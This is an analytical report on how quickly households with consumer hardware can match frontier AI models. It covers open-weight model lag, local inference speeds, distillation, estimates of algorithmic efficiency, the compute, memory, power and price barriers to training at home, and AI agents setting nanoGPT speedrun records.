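The gap has closed in the board game Go. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing millions of games against itself. It won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the training games for its successor, AlphaZero.

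In 2019 David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, published KataGo, a program that also learned by playing itself. Wu found ways for it to learn more from each game, such as training its network to predict which player would control each point on the board as well as who would win. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. ELF OpenGo had trained on thousands of GPUs for about two weeks.

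Jane Street supplied the computers, so this was not yet a hobbyist's result. But the run would have taken one GPU about 1.4 years, and gaming cards of similar speed went on sale in 2020. Two of them could have repeated it in less than a year, for about the hobbyist price. The lag for training a superhuman Go program from scratch was therefore three or four years.

DeepMind had stopped developing AlphaGo, but KataGo kept improving, and professional players now study with KataGo. Go also suits small budgets because the program produces its own training data and a fairly small network is enough to beat any human. Language models, by contrast, need an enormous amount of text, and the companies that make them are still increasing their spending.

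### Running models that companies have released

People who only want to run a model are months behind the frontier instead of years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that run on a single gaming card lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The average lag was between six and eight months on GPQA, on another test of knowledge and reasoning, and on a combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It was about 12 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

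The 2026 results look similar. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model, the same overall score as GPT-5 at its medium setting. GPT-5 was then eight months old and had a higher setting, so the full lag was probably a little longer than eight months. Qwen was better at multi-step tasks but much worse on facts, scoring −42 to GPT-5's −10 on a test that measures both factual knowledge and how well a model avoids making things up. Artificial Analysis notes that models with more parameters tend to recall more facts.

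Its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 52 in August. According to Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026), this matched the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, and was one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters.

Better models account for nearly all of this progress, because home computers have barely changed. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, the most Apple offered. The best model's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. A score of 20 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 10, so these scores do not support the article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months.

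The lag is shorter for open-weight models of any size. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, 368.

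The lag grows every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, 29 days before the comparison. Other major releases since 2024 started out 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 days (Ergo) behind. Using its own index, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026.

These figures are probably too low. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that holds for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the true lag is nearer six months. Some of the extra gap may be artificial, because people who run private tests on open models often use outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

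### What fits in a home computer

Most leading open-weight models are far too large for a household to run at a useful speed. Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 already had a trillion in 2025. Storing each of Ergo's parameters in about four bits, a common way to shrink a model with some loss of quality, would still take nearly 600 gigabytes. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need about twenty cards, which cost around $100,000 at 2026 prices. Epoch AI calculates that the limit for one such card is about 40 billion parameters, once some memory is set aside for the conversation.

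Speed depends mostly on how fast the computer can read its memory, because it has to read every parameter in use to produce each token:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the parameters in use

Qwen3.8 27B takes up 17 gigabytes when compressed to about four bits per parameter. Without further tricks, a computer has to read all of that from memory to generate each token. The DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer for AI, reads 273 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 16 tokens a second. A top gaming card reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 105 tokens a second.

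| Model | Where it runs | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | high-end MacBook Pro or DGX Spark | 15 to 30 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | PC with a 12-gigabyte gaming card | 50 to 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's service | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's service | 184 |

The figures for Qwen3.8 27B and the two OpenAI models come from Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*. Willison also made the DGX Spark about 72% faster with a method that guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them.

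Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is faster despite having more than four times as many parameters because its design, called a mixture of experts, uses only 6 billion of them for each token (Willison, 2026). Williams describes Strata, a free program that keeps the most frequently used parts of the model on the graphics card and the rest in ordinary memory. It needs a computer with at least 32 gigabytes of memory and about 80 gigabytes of storage. The speeds in the table are the Strata project's own figures for an RTX 5070, a card that launched at $549, so a suitable PC costs well under $5,000. Williams had some trouble installing the program. The model got facts wrong about Hackaday, the website Williams writes for, but did better at finding faults in code.

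Slow output matters more for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When Willison asked Qwen3.8 27B for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, it took 21 minutes at the default setting and produced about 22,000 tokens of reasoning first. With reasoning off, it took a little over two minutes, but the drawing was worse. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model a score of 20 on a newer, harder version of the index at its highest reasoning setting and 10 with reasoning off. The Pedal Assist Coding blog found that the model, running on a Mac Studio with 64 gigabytes of memory, took 15 to 20 times as long as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on some work.

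Even so, people do useful work with these models. Georgi Gerganov, who wrote llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, used an earlier 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for coding almost daily, partly on a PC with a top gaming card. Willison (2026) quotes him describing the jobs as "small mundane tasks".

### Fine-tuning and distillation

A person can also improve a released model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples, for instance to teach it a company's documents or a particular style. This takes far less computing than training a model from scratch because the original training already covered the language and most of the facts.

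Memory was the main obstacle to training at home, since ordinary training needs several times as much memory as running the model. In 2023 researchers at the University of Washington introduced QLoRA, which compresses the model's existing parameters to four bits each, then keeps them fixed while training a small set of additional ones. They used it to fine-tune a 33-billion-parameter model on one gaming graphics card in less than 12 hours.

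Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used examples written by its large reasoning model, R1, to train Qwen2.5 32B, an Alibaba model small enough to run on one gaming graphics card. The smaller model's GPQA score rose from 47% to 62%, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1, the best model on that test at the time, scored 75%.

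Distillation can also be very cheap. The same month, a team led by Stanford University researchers trained the same Alibaba model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's models. The resulting model, s1, scored 59.6% on GPQA. Renting the 16 H100s for the 26 minutes of training would cost about $20. When the team used DeepSeek R1's answers instead, the score rose to 63.6%.

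Most of the ability must have been in the Alibaba model already, since 1,000 examples cannot teach much science. The examples probably taught it to reason at length before answering. Training a smaller model on a larger one's answers works less well when the smaller model lacks the underlying knowledge. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the models picked up its confident style but not its accuracy. Raters were impressed at first, but more careful tests showed little improvement on tasks outside the examples.

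## Do better algorithms help households more than large laboratories?

The cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, partly because training methods improved. But large companies use better methods too, so the improvements don't necessarily bring households closer to the frontier. That depends on whether small training runs gain as much as big ones, and on what the companies do with the savings.

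### How fast training gets cheaper

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training an image-recognition model to AlexNet's level took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. For language models, the usual estimate was that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2023. This estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

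Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a faster fall, of about sixfold a year. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability and assumed that

ability = *k* × ln(training operations) + *b*,

where *k* is how much extra computing helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the best models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

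The result depends heavily on *k*. The three generations, taken separately, gave annual falls of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold, and the full uncertainty range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives a much higher estimate. It tracks the smallest training run that had reached each score on the Artificial Analysis index between 2023 and 2025. The computing needed fell 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how the scores are averaged. After considering other evidence, the researcher put the rate at 20-fold a year as a best guess, with a likely range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

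The two estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues left out models known to have learned from a stronger model's answers. MIRI included them and did not count the computing used to train the stronger model. Many recent models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computing from training to running. And the first model to reach a score may have used more computing than it needed. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first to reach one of the levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less computing, by MIRI's estimates, and methods had not improved that much in a week.

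Still, some of the rapid catching up is real. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on tests with roughly a tenth of the training computing, an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year. The higher estimates are probably a better guide for somebody copying an existing ability, and the lower ones for a laboratory trying to go further. Copying takes this little computing only because somebody else has already developed the original.

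### The same discovery at two budgets

A better method produces both the access effect and the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. Suppose a household has $10,000, a laboratory has $100 million, and every tenfold increase in spending adds ten points to a model's score. A method that makes training ten times cheaper then adds ten points to both scores.

| | Household's score | Laboratory's score |
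|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 | 80 |
| After one tenfold improvement | 50 | 90 |
| After four | 80 | 120 |
| After four, if the laboratory also spends ten times as much | 80 | 130 |
| After four, if nobody can score above 100 | 80 | 100 |

After four improvements, the household can do what only the laboratory could do at the start, but it is still 40 points behind. The gap closes only in the last case, where two more improvements would bring both to 100.

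In practice, laboratories' budgets have been growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses growth rates of about 1.3-fold a year for the computing a dollar buys and 3.7-fold for companies' spending on computing. With methods also improving sixfold a year, a household on a fixed budget would gain the equivalent of about eight times as much computing each year, compared with about 29 times as much for a laboratory that put all its extra spending into training.

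### The case for convergence

Being 29 times better off matters less if extra computing becomes less and less useful. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small budgets will eventually produce models almost as good as the best. They start from a formula that researchers have fitted to many training runs:

loss = *A* × *C*^(−α) + *L*₀

Loss measures prediction error in the NanoGPT speedrun, and *C* is the number of training operations. *L*₀ is a floor of 1.7, for the part of human text that nobody could predict. With α at 0.155, halving the loss above the floor takes almost 90 times as much computing.

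Suppose a household and a laboratory both start with $1,000. The household's budget stays there, and the laboratory's grows by a factor *s* every year. Both benefit from better hardware (*h*) and better methods (*a*). After *t* years, the difference in loss is

gap = *A* × [(*h* × *a*)^*t* × *C*₀]^(−α) − *A* × [(*h* × *a* × *s*)^*t* × *C*₀]^(−α),

where *C*₀ is the computing that $1,000 bought at the start. Gundlach and colleagues set *h* at 1.4, *a* at 2.8 and *s* at about 3.6. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap rises at first and then closes.

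| Years | Laboratory's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | about $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | over $100 trillion | 0.01 |

A gap of 0.20 means that the laboratory's model typically gives the correct token a probability about 22% higher than the household's model does. After twenty years the difference is about 1%. By then the laboratory would need to spend roughly the world's annual economic output on one training run, so its budget would have to stop growing much earlier, which would help the household catch up.

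The paper's data only partly support this. For people who pay to use a model, the gap between cheap models and the best ones narrowed quickly. For training, Gundlach and colleagues had to use model size as a rough stand-in for training cost, and the gap between small models and the best ones seemed constant or growing.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes recent models good. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares loss with a combined index of ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, meaning it was better at predicting text, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Gundlach and colleagues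 acknowledge that their argument may not hold for models that learn from something other than a fixed body of human text.

### Convergence depends on the measure

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), a group that includes all three *Meek Models* researchers, have since narrowed the claim. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* proves that on any score with an upper limit, a small budget eventually catches up with one that grows exponentially faster, provided both keep improving. If a score has no upper limit, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of computing. That quantity grows extremely slowly, rising by only 0.69 when computing increases from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations.

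The same improvement can look like convergence on one measure and divergence on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps and the model has to get every one right. The longest task it can finish half the time is then

number of steps ≈ 0.69 ÷ error rate per step.

In this invented example, the household's error rate falls tenfold while the laboratory's falls a hundredfold:

| | Error per step | Success on a ten-step task | Longest task finished half the time |
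|---|---|---|---|
| Household, at first | 1% | 90% | 69 steps |
| Laboratory, at first | 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |
| Household, later | 0.1% | 99% | 693 steps |
| Laboratory, later | 0.001% | 99.99% | about 69,000 steps |

On the ten-step task, the gap shrinks from about nine percentage points to one, but the laboratory's lead in task length grows from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100. A programmer who checks the model's work every few minutes would soon have little reason to pay for the better model, but one who wants to hand over a month's work would still need it.

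In chess, similarly, a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so the gap has closed for anyone who only wants to beat humans, but a stronger program can still beat the phone. Fogelson and colleagues think cheap models may also eventually reach fixed thresholds like those Toner describes, such as being able to help a novice reproduce a known software vulnerability. But the proofs don't establish how long convergence takes, and the gap can grow for years first.

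### Methods that pay off only at scale

The argument so far has assumed that a better method helps every training run by the same factor. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) question this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguishing methods that help at any scale from those that help mainly in large runs. They tested several methods on two small models based on GPT-2, training each model for 50,000 steps and comparing the steps needed to reach the same loss with and without each method. In their results, a figure of 2 means the method halved the computing needed, and a figure below 1 means it made training less efficient.

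| Method | Model with 50 million parameters | Model with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the distance between words) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way of using GPU memory | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each word takes account of only some earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

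The methods in the first three rows favor households, since they helped the smaller model most. The last two methods hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. That fits the idea that they need scale, but neither produced a meaningful gain in the experiment. The evidence for large gains comes instead from published results. For example, Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 20 to 50 when Google researchers introduced it in 2017.

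*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers with the older type of network they replaced, at sizes of up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to about 10²² operations, which the paper takes as the size of a notable training run in 2023 (the very largest runs used far more), gives an estimated total improvement of about 3,400-fold since 2012. Two advances whose benefits depend on scale, the Transformer and a better rule for dividing computing between a bigger model and more data, account for 88% of that improvement when measured logarithmically. For very small runs, the total improvement may have been only about 20-fold, less than the gain from cheaper chips over a decade. The 3,400-fold estimate extrapolates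 from tiny models across about six orders of magnitude, so it is much less certain than the finding that better algorithms help larger runs more.

However, households can eventually reach what was once "large scale". The Transformer's original experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a top gaming card could now do in a few weeks. An advance that only a laboratory could exploit in 2017 is now useful at home. Methods that depend on scale therefore tend to delay households' gains rather than prevent them, but by the time a household can use one, the laboratories have probably moved on to methods that need still larger runs.

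### Who can discover the methods

Households could still gain if they could find new methods themselves. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing the original researchers used to develop them. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, the same equipment as in the speedrun. About half would also have been possible with no more total computing than was used to train GPT-2.

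Nine of the 36 algorithms took almost no computing operations to develop, because they did the same arithmetic more efficiently and researchers could check the result without training a whole model. But developing one of them, a way of splitting a model across many GPUs, still used equipment equivalent to about fifty H100s.

These figures probably overstate what researchers with little computing power can do. Barnett counted only experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and methods that companies kept secret. Among innovations that needed significant computing, the number of operations used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need equipment equal to about 1,000 H100s.

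Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, thinks the most valuable discoveries cannot be made on small budgets. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) attributes perhaps 99% of past gains to methods that need scale. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer organisations can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can use.

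Even when somebody with a modest budget finds a good method, publishing it gives it to large companies as well, as happened with Muon.

### Where the savings go

In early 2025 an Epoch AI essay argued that better methods would lead AI companies to need more chips, although many commentators had predicted they would need fewer after DeepSeek-V3 matched Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about a tenth of the computing. Better methods make a large training run more worthwhile because the same money buys a more capable model. They also make AI cheaper to use, and if it can replace other things businesses pay for, especially labour, customers may buy so much more that total spending rises.

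This does not happen with every technology. More efficient cars, for example, mostly reduce spending on fuel. Computing's share of the economy rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, even as computing became enormously cheaper, then fell as the market became saturated. The essay accepts that AI spending could follow the same course if people stop finding new uses for AI.

By 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on computing was still growing three- or fourfold a year, which contradicts the prediction that more efficient algorithms would reduce it. This does not prove that better algorithms caused the growth, since investors' expectations and customer demand also affect spending.

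However, not all of the extra money has gone into bigger training runs. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a figure companies had probably passed in 2025. Kaplan concludes that better methods have improved recent models more than bigger runs have, but still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These relatively small runs bring frontier training closer to households' reach than the companies' budgets suggest, though discovering how to do it is still very expensive.

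The evidence as of 2026 fits Pilz and colleagues' account better than rapid convergence. Models like GPT-3 came within reach of home equipment about six years after OpenAI's original, which is the access effect. Meanwhile, the best models gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index after September 2024, compared with about 6 for models that do not reason at length. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, up from 150 for GPT-5 ten months earlier. *Meek Models* may still be right about tasks with a natural ceiling, and Go is already an example. Open-ended work, such as research and long programming projects, shows no sign yet of a ceiling that would let households catch up.

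## What would it take to train a frontier model at home?

A household would need as much computing as a frontier training run uses, a figure companies rarely publish. The best guide is Kaplan's statement of 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That was less than many outsiders had assumed, but 10²⁶ operations is still tens of thousands of times more than one gaming card can do in a year.

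### How big the runs are

According to the Chinese news article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, posted the same figure that day and added that many of the models had used much less. McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN pointed out on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

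"Most" does not rule out that the largest models used more. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of AI companies' hardware, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did, and perhaps Opus 5.5 too. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10²⁶, and Opus 5 possibly did too. Before the announcement, Nesov had guessed that the original Opus 4 run used the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips, and afterwards halved that to 25,000. Nesov's working figure for Fable 5 is 3 × 10²⁶.

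Earlier evidence also suggests that modest training runs can produce good models. In early 2025 Anthropic told Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though the company expected future models to be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). An H100 rents for about $3 an hour and sustains perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. At those rates, $30 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and 10²⁶ operations cost about $210 million.

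Other companies may use more. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in April 2026 that today's large models take over 10²⁶ operations, a trillion times as many as early systems needed in 2010 (Climateer Investing's *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026) reprints the essay). Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but cannot see their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). No one else outside those companies can see them either. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that independent estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that researchers have no estimate for half the models.

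### The household calculation

Nvidia rates the RTX 5090, its top gaming card, at about 105 trillion general operations a second. The card also has special units for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in training an AI model, and these reach about 420 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Training programs seldom get much more than a third of that peak speed, because the chip spends time waiting for data. A well-tuned program might sustain 150 trillion operations a second. A badly tuned one, or one that keeps fetching the model from slower memory, might manage 40 trillion.

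For the well-tuned card, the sum is:

1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds = 4.7 × 10²¹ operations a year

10²⁶ ÷ (4.7 × 10²¹) ≈ 21,000

One card would need 21,000 years, or 79,000 at the slower speed. The time until a household could do the job in one year follows from the formula for steady price falls, with the shortfall in place of the price ratio:

years to wait = log(shortfall) ÷ log(hardware gain × efficiency gain)

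Suppose the computing power a dollar buys in graphics cards grows 1.4-fold a year. The table combines this growth with the three estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given ability falls, which come from studies of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | One slow card | One well-tuned card | Ten well-tuned cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only hardware improves | 33.5 years | 29.6 years | 22.8 years |
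| 3-fold | 7.9 years | 6.9 years | 5.3 years |
| 6-fold | 5.3 years | 4.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 60-fold | 2.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |

The speed of the card and the exact size of the run matter little compared with how fast training efficiency improves. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, matching it would take about six months longer at the sixfold rate. Even a thirtyfold error would add only 1.6 years, though it would add ten years if only hardware were improving.

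The estimate therefore depends mostly on the efficiency rate. The 60-fold figure is the least suitable because it partly reflects copying from stronger models. The lower rates may also be too optimistic for a household, because many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. A household that got only part of the benefit could wait several years longer than the table suggests.

All these dates are for matching the Claude models of 2026. If the best models keep gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, they will have gained some 65 points after 4.7 years, twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5. Some of that progress has already happened inside the laboratories. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the last scores well above Fable 5.2.

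### Memory

Training takes at least 12 bytes of memory per parameter, according to *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Two bytes hold the parameter, two hold its gradient (the direction in which training should adjust it) and eight hold two running averages that the usual training procedure needs. Training a model with a trillion parameters therefore takes at least 12 terabytes, the combined memory of 375 RTX 5090s.

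The largest models may be several times bigger. A commenter on the post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses, based on the memory capacity of the chips the companies probably use, that Anthropic's Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters and that an OpenAI model code-named Spud has 6 or 7 trillion. Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the arithmetic, but the computer still has to store every parameter.

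MegaTrain avoids the limit by keeping everything in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper, and using the graphics chip only for arithmetic. It copies one layer of the model to the chip, does that layer's calculations, and discards the layer while the next one arrives. After the last layer, it works back through the model to calculate the gradients and sends them to ordinary memory, where the main processor updates the parameters. It also discards most intermediate results and recalculates them when needed.

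Yuan and colleagues used this method to train a model with 120 billion parameters on a single H200, a data-centre chip, in a server with 1.5 terabytes of memory. On a smaller model, the method ran 1.84 times as fast as a widely used program that also moves data off the chip.

The link between the two kinds of memory slows training. In the paper's main set-up, it carries about 26 gigabytes a second. Sending a trillion parameters across it once, at two bytes each, takes 77 seconds, and each training step needs at least two such transfers. Over 100,000 steps, the transfers alone would take about six months. The RTX 5090's newer link is roughly twice as fast, and processing more text in each step can make the delay matter less, since the transfer time doesn't depend on the amount of text.

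The method does not reduce the arithmetic training requires. MegaTrain sustained 250 trillion operations a second on another data-centre chip with a much faster link, and at that speed 10²⁶ operations would take about 12,700 years. Yuan and colleagues built MegaTrain mainly for people who want to adjust finished models, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

Twelve terabytes of server memory would also cost $60,000 to $144,000 at the paper's price of $5 to $12 a gigabyte. Solid-state drives cost about 10 cents a gigabyte, or about $1,200 for the same capacity, but reading all of it once would take 14 to 40 minutes. Reading it once per step for 100,000 steps would take roughly three to eight years.

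A household might not need a trillion parameters, though. Small models have been catching up with larger ones from earlier in the same year, as Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B did in August 2026. By the 12-byte rule, training a model of that size needs about 324 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the 320 gigabytes on ten RTX 5090s. If small models keep improving, memory will make home training expensive but won't prevent it.

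### Electricity and heat

An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, more than the two cards that trained AlexNet combined. Running one at full power for a year uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $900 at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly the average American price. Ten cards would cost about $9,000 a year to run and use nearly five times as much electricity as a typical American home.

An ordinary American socket circuit can safely supply about 1,440 watts for long periods, enough for two cards and little else. Ten cards and the computers that hold them need 6 or 7 kilowatts, similar to an electric-car charger. An electrician can install that supply, but the cards would run continuously, whereas a car charger stops after a few hours. All the power ends up as heat, about as much as four electric heaters would produce. In summer, air conditioning might add another third to the electricity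 bill.

These problems are manageable for somebody prepared to spend $50,000 on cards, but they limit how much a household can gain by buying more. Doing 10²⁶ operations on today's gaming cards would use about 106 million kilowatt-hours, and the electricity alone would cost $19 million. Top gaming cards have improved partly by drawing more power, which helps a household only until it reaches the limit of its wiring.

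### Prices in late 2026

The assumed 1.4-fold yearly gain has not held over the last two years. An RTX 5090 now sells for about two and a half times its January 2025 launch price, and gains of 1.4-fold a year would take 2.7 years to undo that increase.

Data centres are the main cause. They need the same memory chips and advanced factories as gaming cards, and their owners can pay more. Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory* lists a 2025 announcement by Micron, one of the three big memory makers, that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to concentrate on AI customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a May 2026 finding that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

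The leading laboratories' demand for chips could still grow a good deal before it exhausts the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in the world. A shortage can end quickly if factories expand or investors lose interest, and second-hand data-centre chips might then become cheap for hobbyists, but a household planning to start training in 2030 cannot count on that.

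### Data, practice tasks and failed experiments

Text is the easiest ingredient to get. FineWeb, a free collection of cleaned web pages that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. It takes up 44 terabytes, which a fast home connection could download in four days. Companies add licensed books, specialist material and text written by other models, so a home model trained only on FineWeb would probably know less about some subjects.

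Reinforcement learning is harder to copy because it requires environments, which are practice tasks with an automatic way to mark the model's attempts. A programming environment might be a piece of software with a fault and a set of tests that pass once the model has fixed it. The leading laboratories do not publish their environments, but volunteers and smaller companies share some, and AI agents can write more. The model also has to produce a great many attempts, one token at a time, which is especially slow on a home computer when the model doesn't fit on the graphics cards.

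Training on a stronger model's answers avoids much of this work. But most leading companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build a competitor, which leaves the open-weight models. A household that copied one of them would also start with a model weaker than the original.

A company spends much less on its final training run than on working out how to do it. At the rental prices above, the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for nearly fifty runs of 10²⁶ operations. Much of that money went to answering customers' requests and running experiments, many of which failed.

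The experiments would add fairly little to a household's wait. If they took nine times as much computing as the final run, the total would be ten times larger, and at the sixfold efficiency rate the wait would be 1.1 years longer. Somebody repeating a published recipe could skip most of them. A mistake in the final run is the bigger danger. If that run occupies every card in the house for a year, a fault in the tenth month could ruin the whole year's work, whereas a laboratory can restart with more chips.

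### AI agents instead of experts

A household would also need someone who knows how to train a large model, and AI agents are starting to supply some of that skill. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al.) found that in 2025 the best models still struggled to reproduce existing improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun, even with detailed hints.

By May 2026, AI agents were setting records in the nanoGPT speedrun. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company, which rents out computing and trains its own models, let two agents work on the contest's optimiser track for two weeks. Contestants on this track try to use as few training steps as possible, and may change only how the program adjusts the parameters, its starting values and its settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, and one of them cut the number of steps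 to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

People then improved their record to 2,600 steps, and the company ran a larger test. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts by 18 models, each with eight H200 chips for up to about nine days and no internet access. The agents started from an ordinary program that needed 3,290 steps and were told only that a better method existed. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random starting points and reach the target on average, so that one lucky run would not be enough.

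| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap to the human record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

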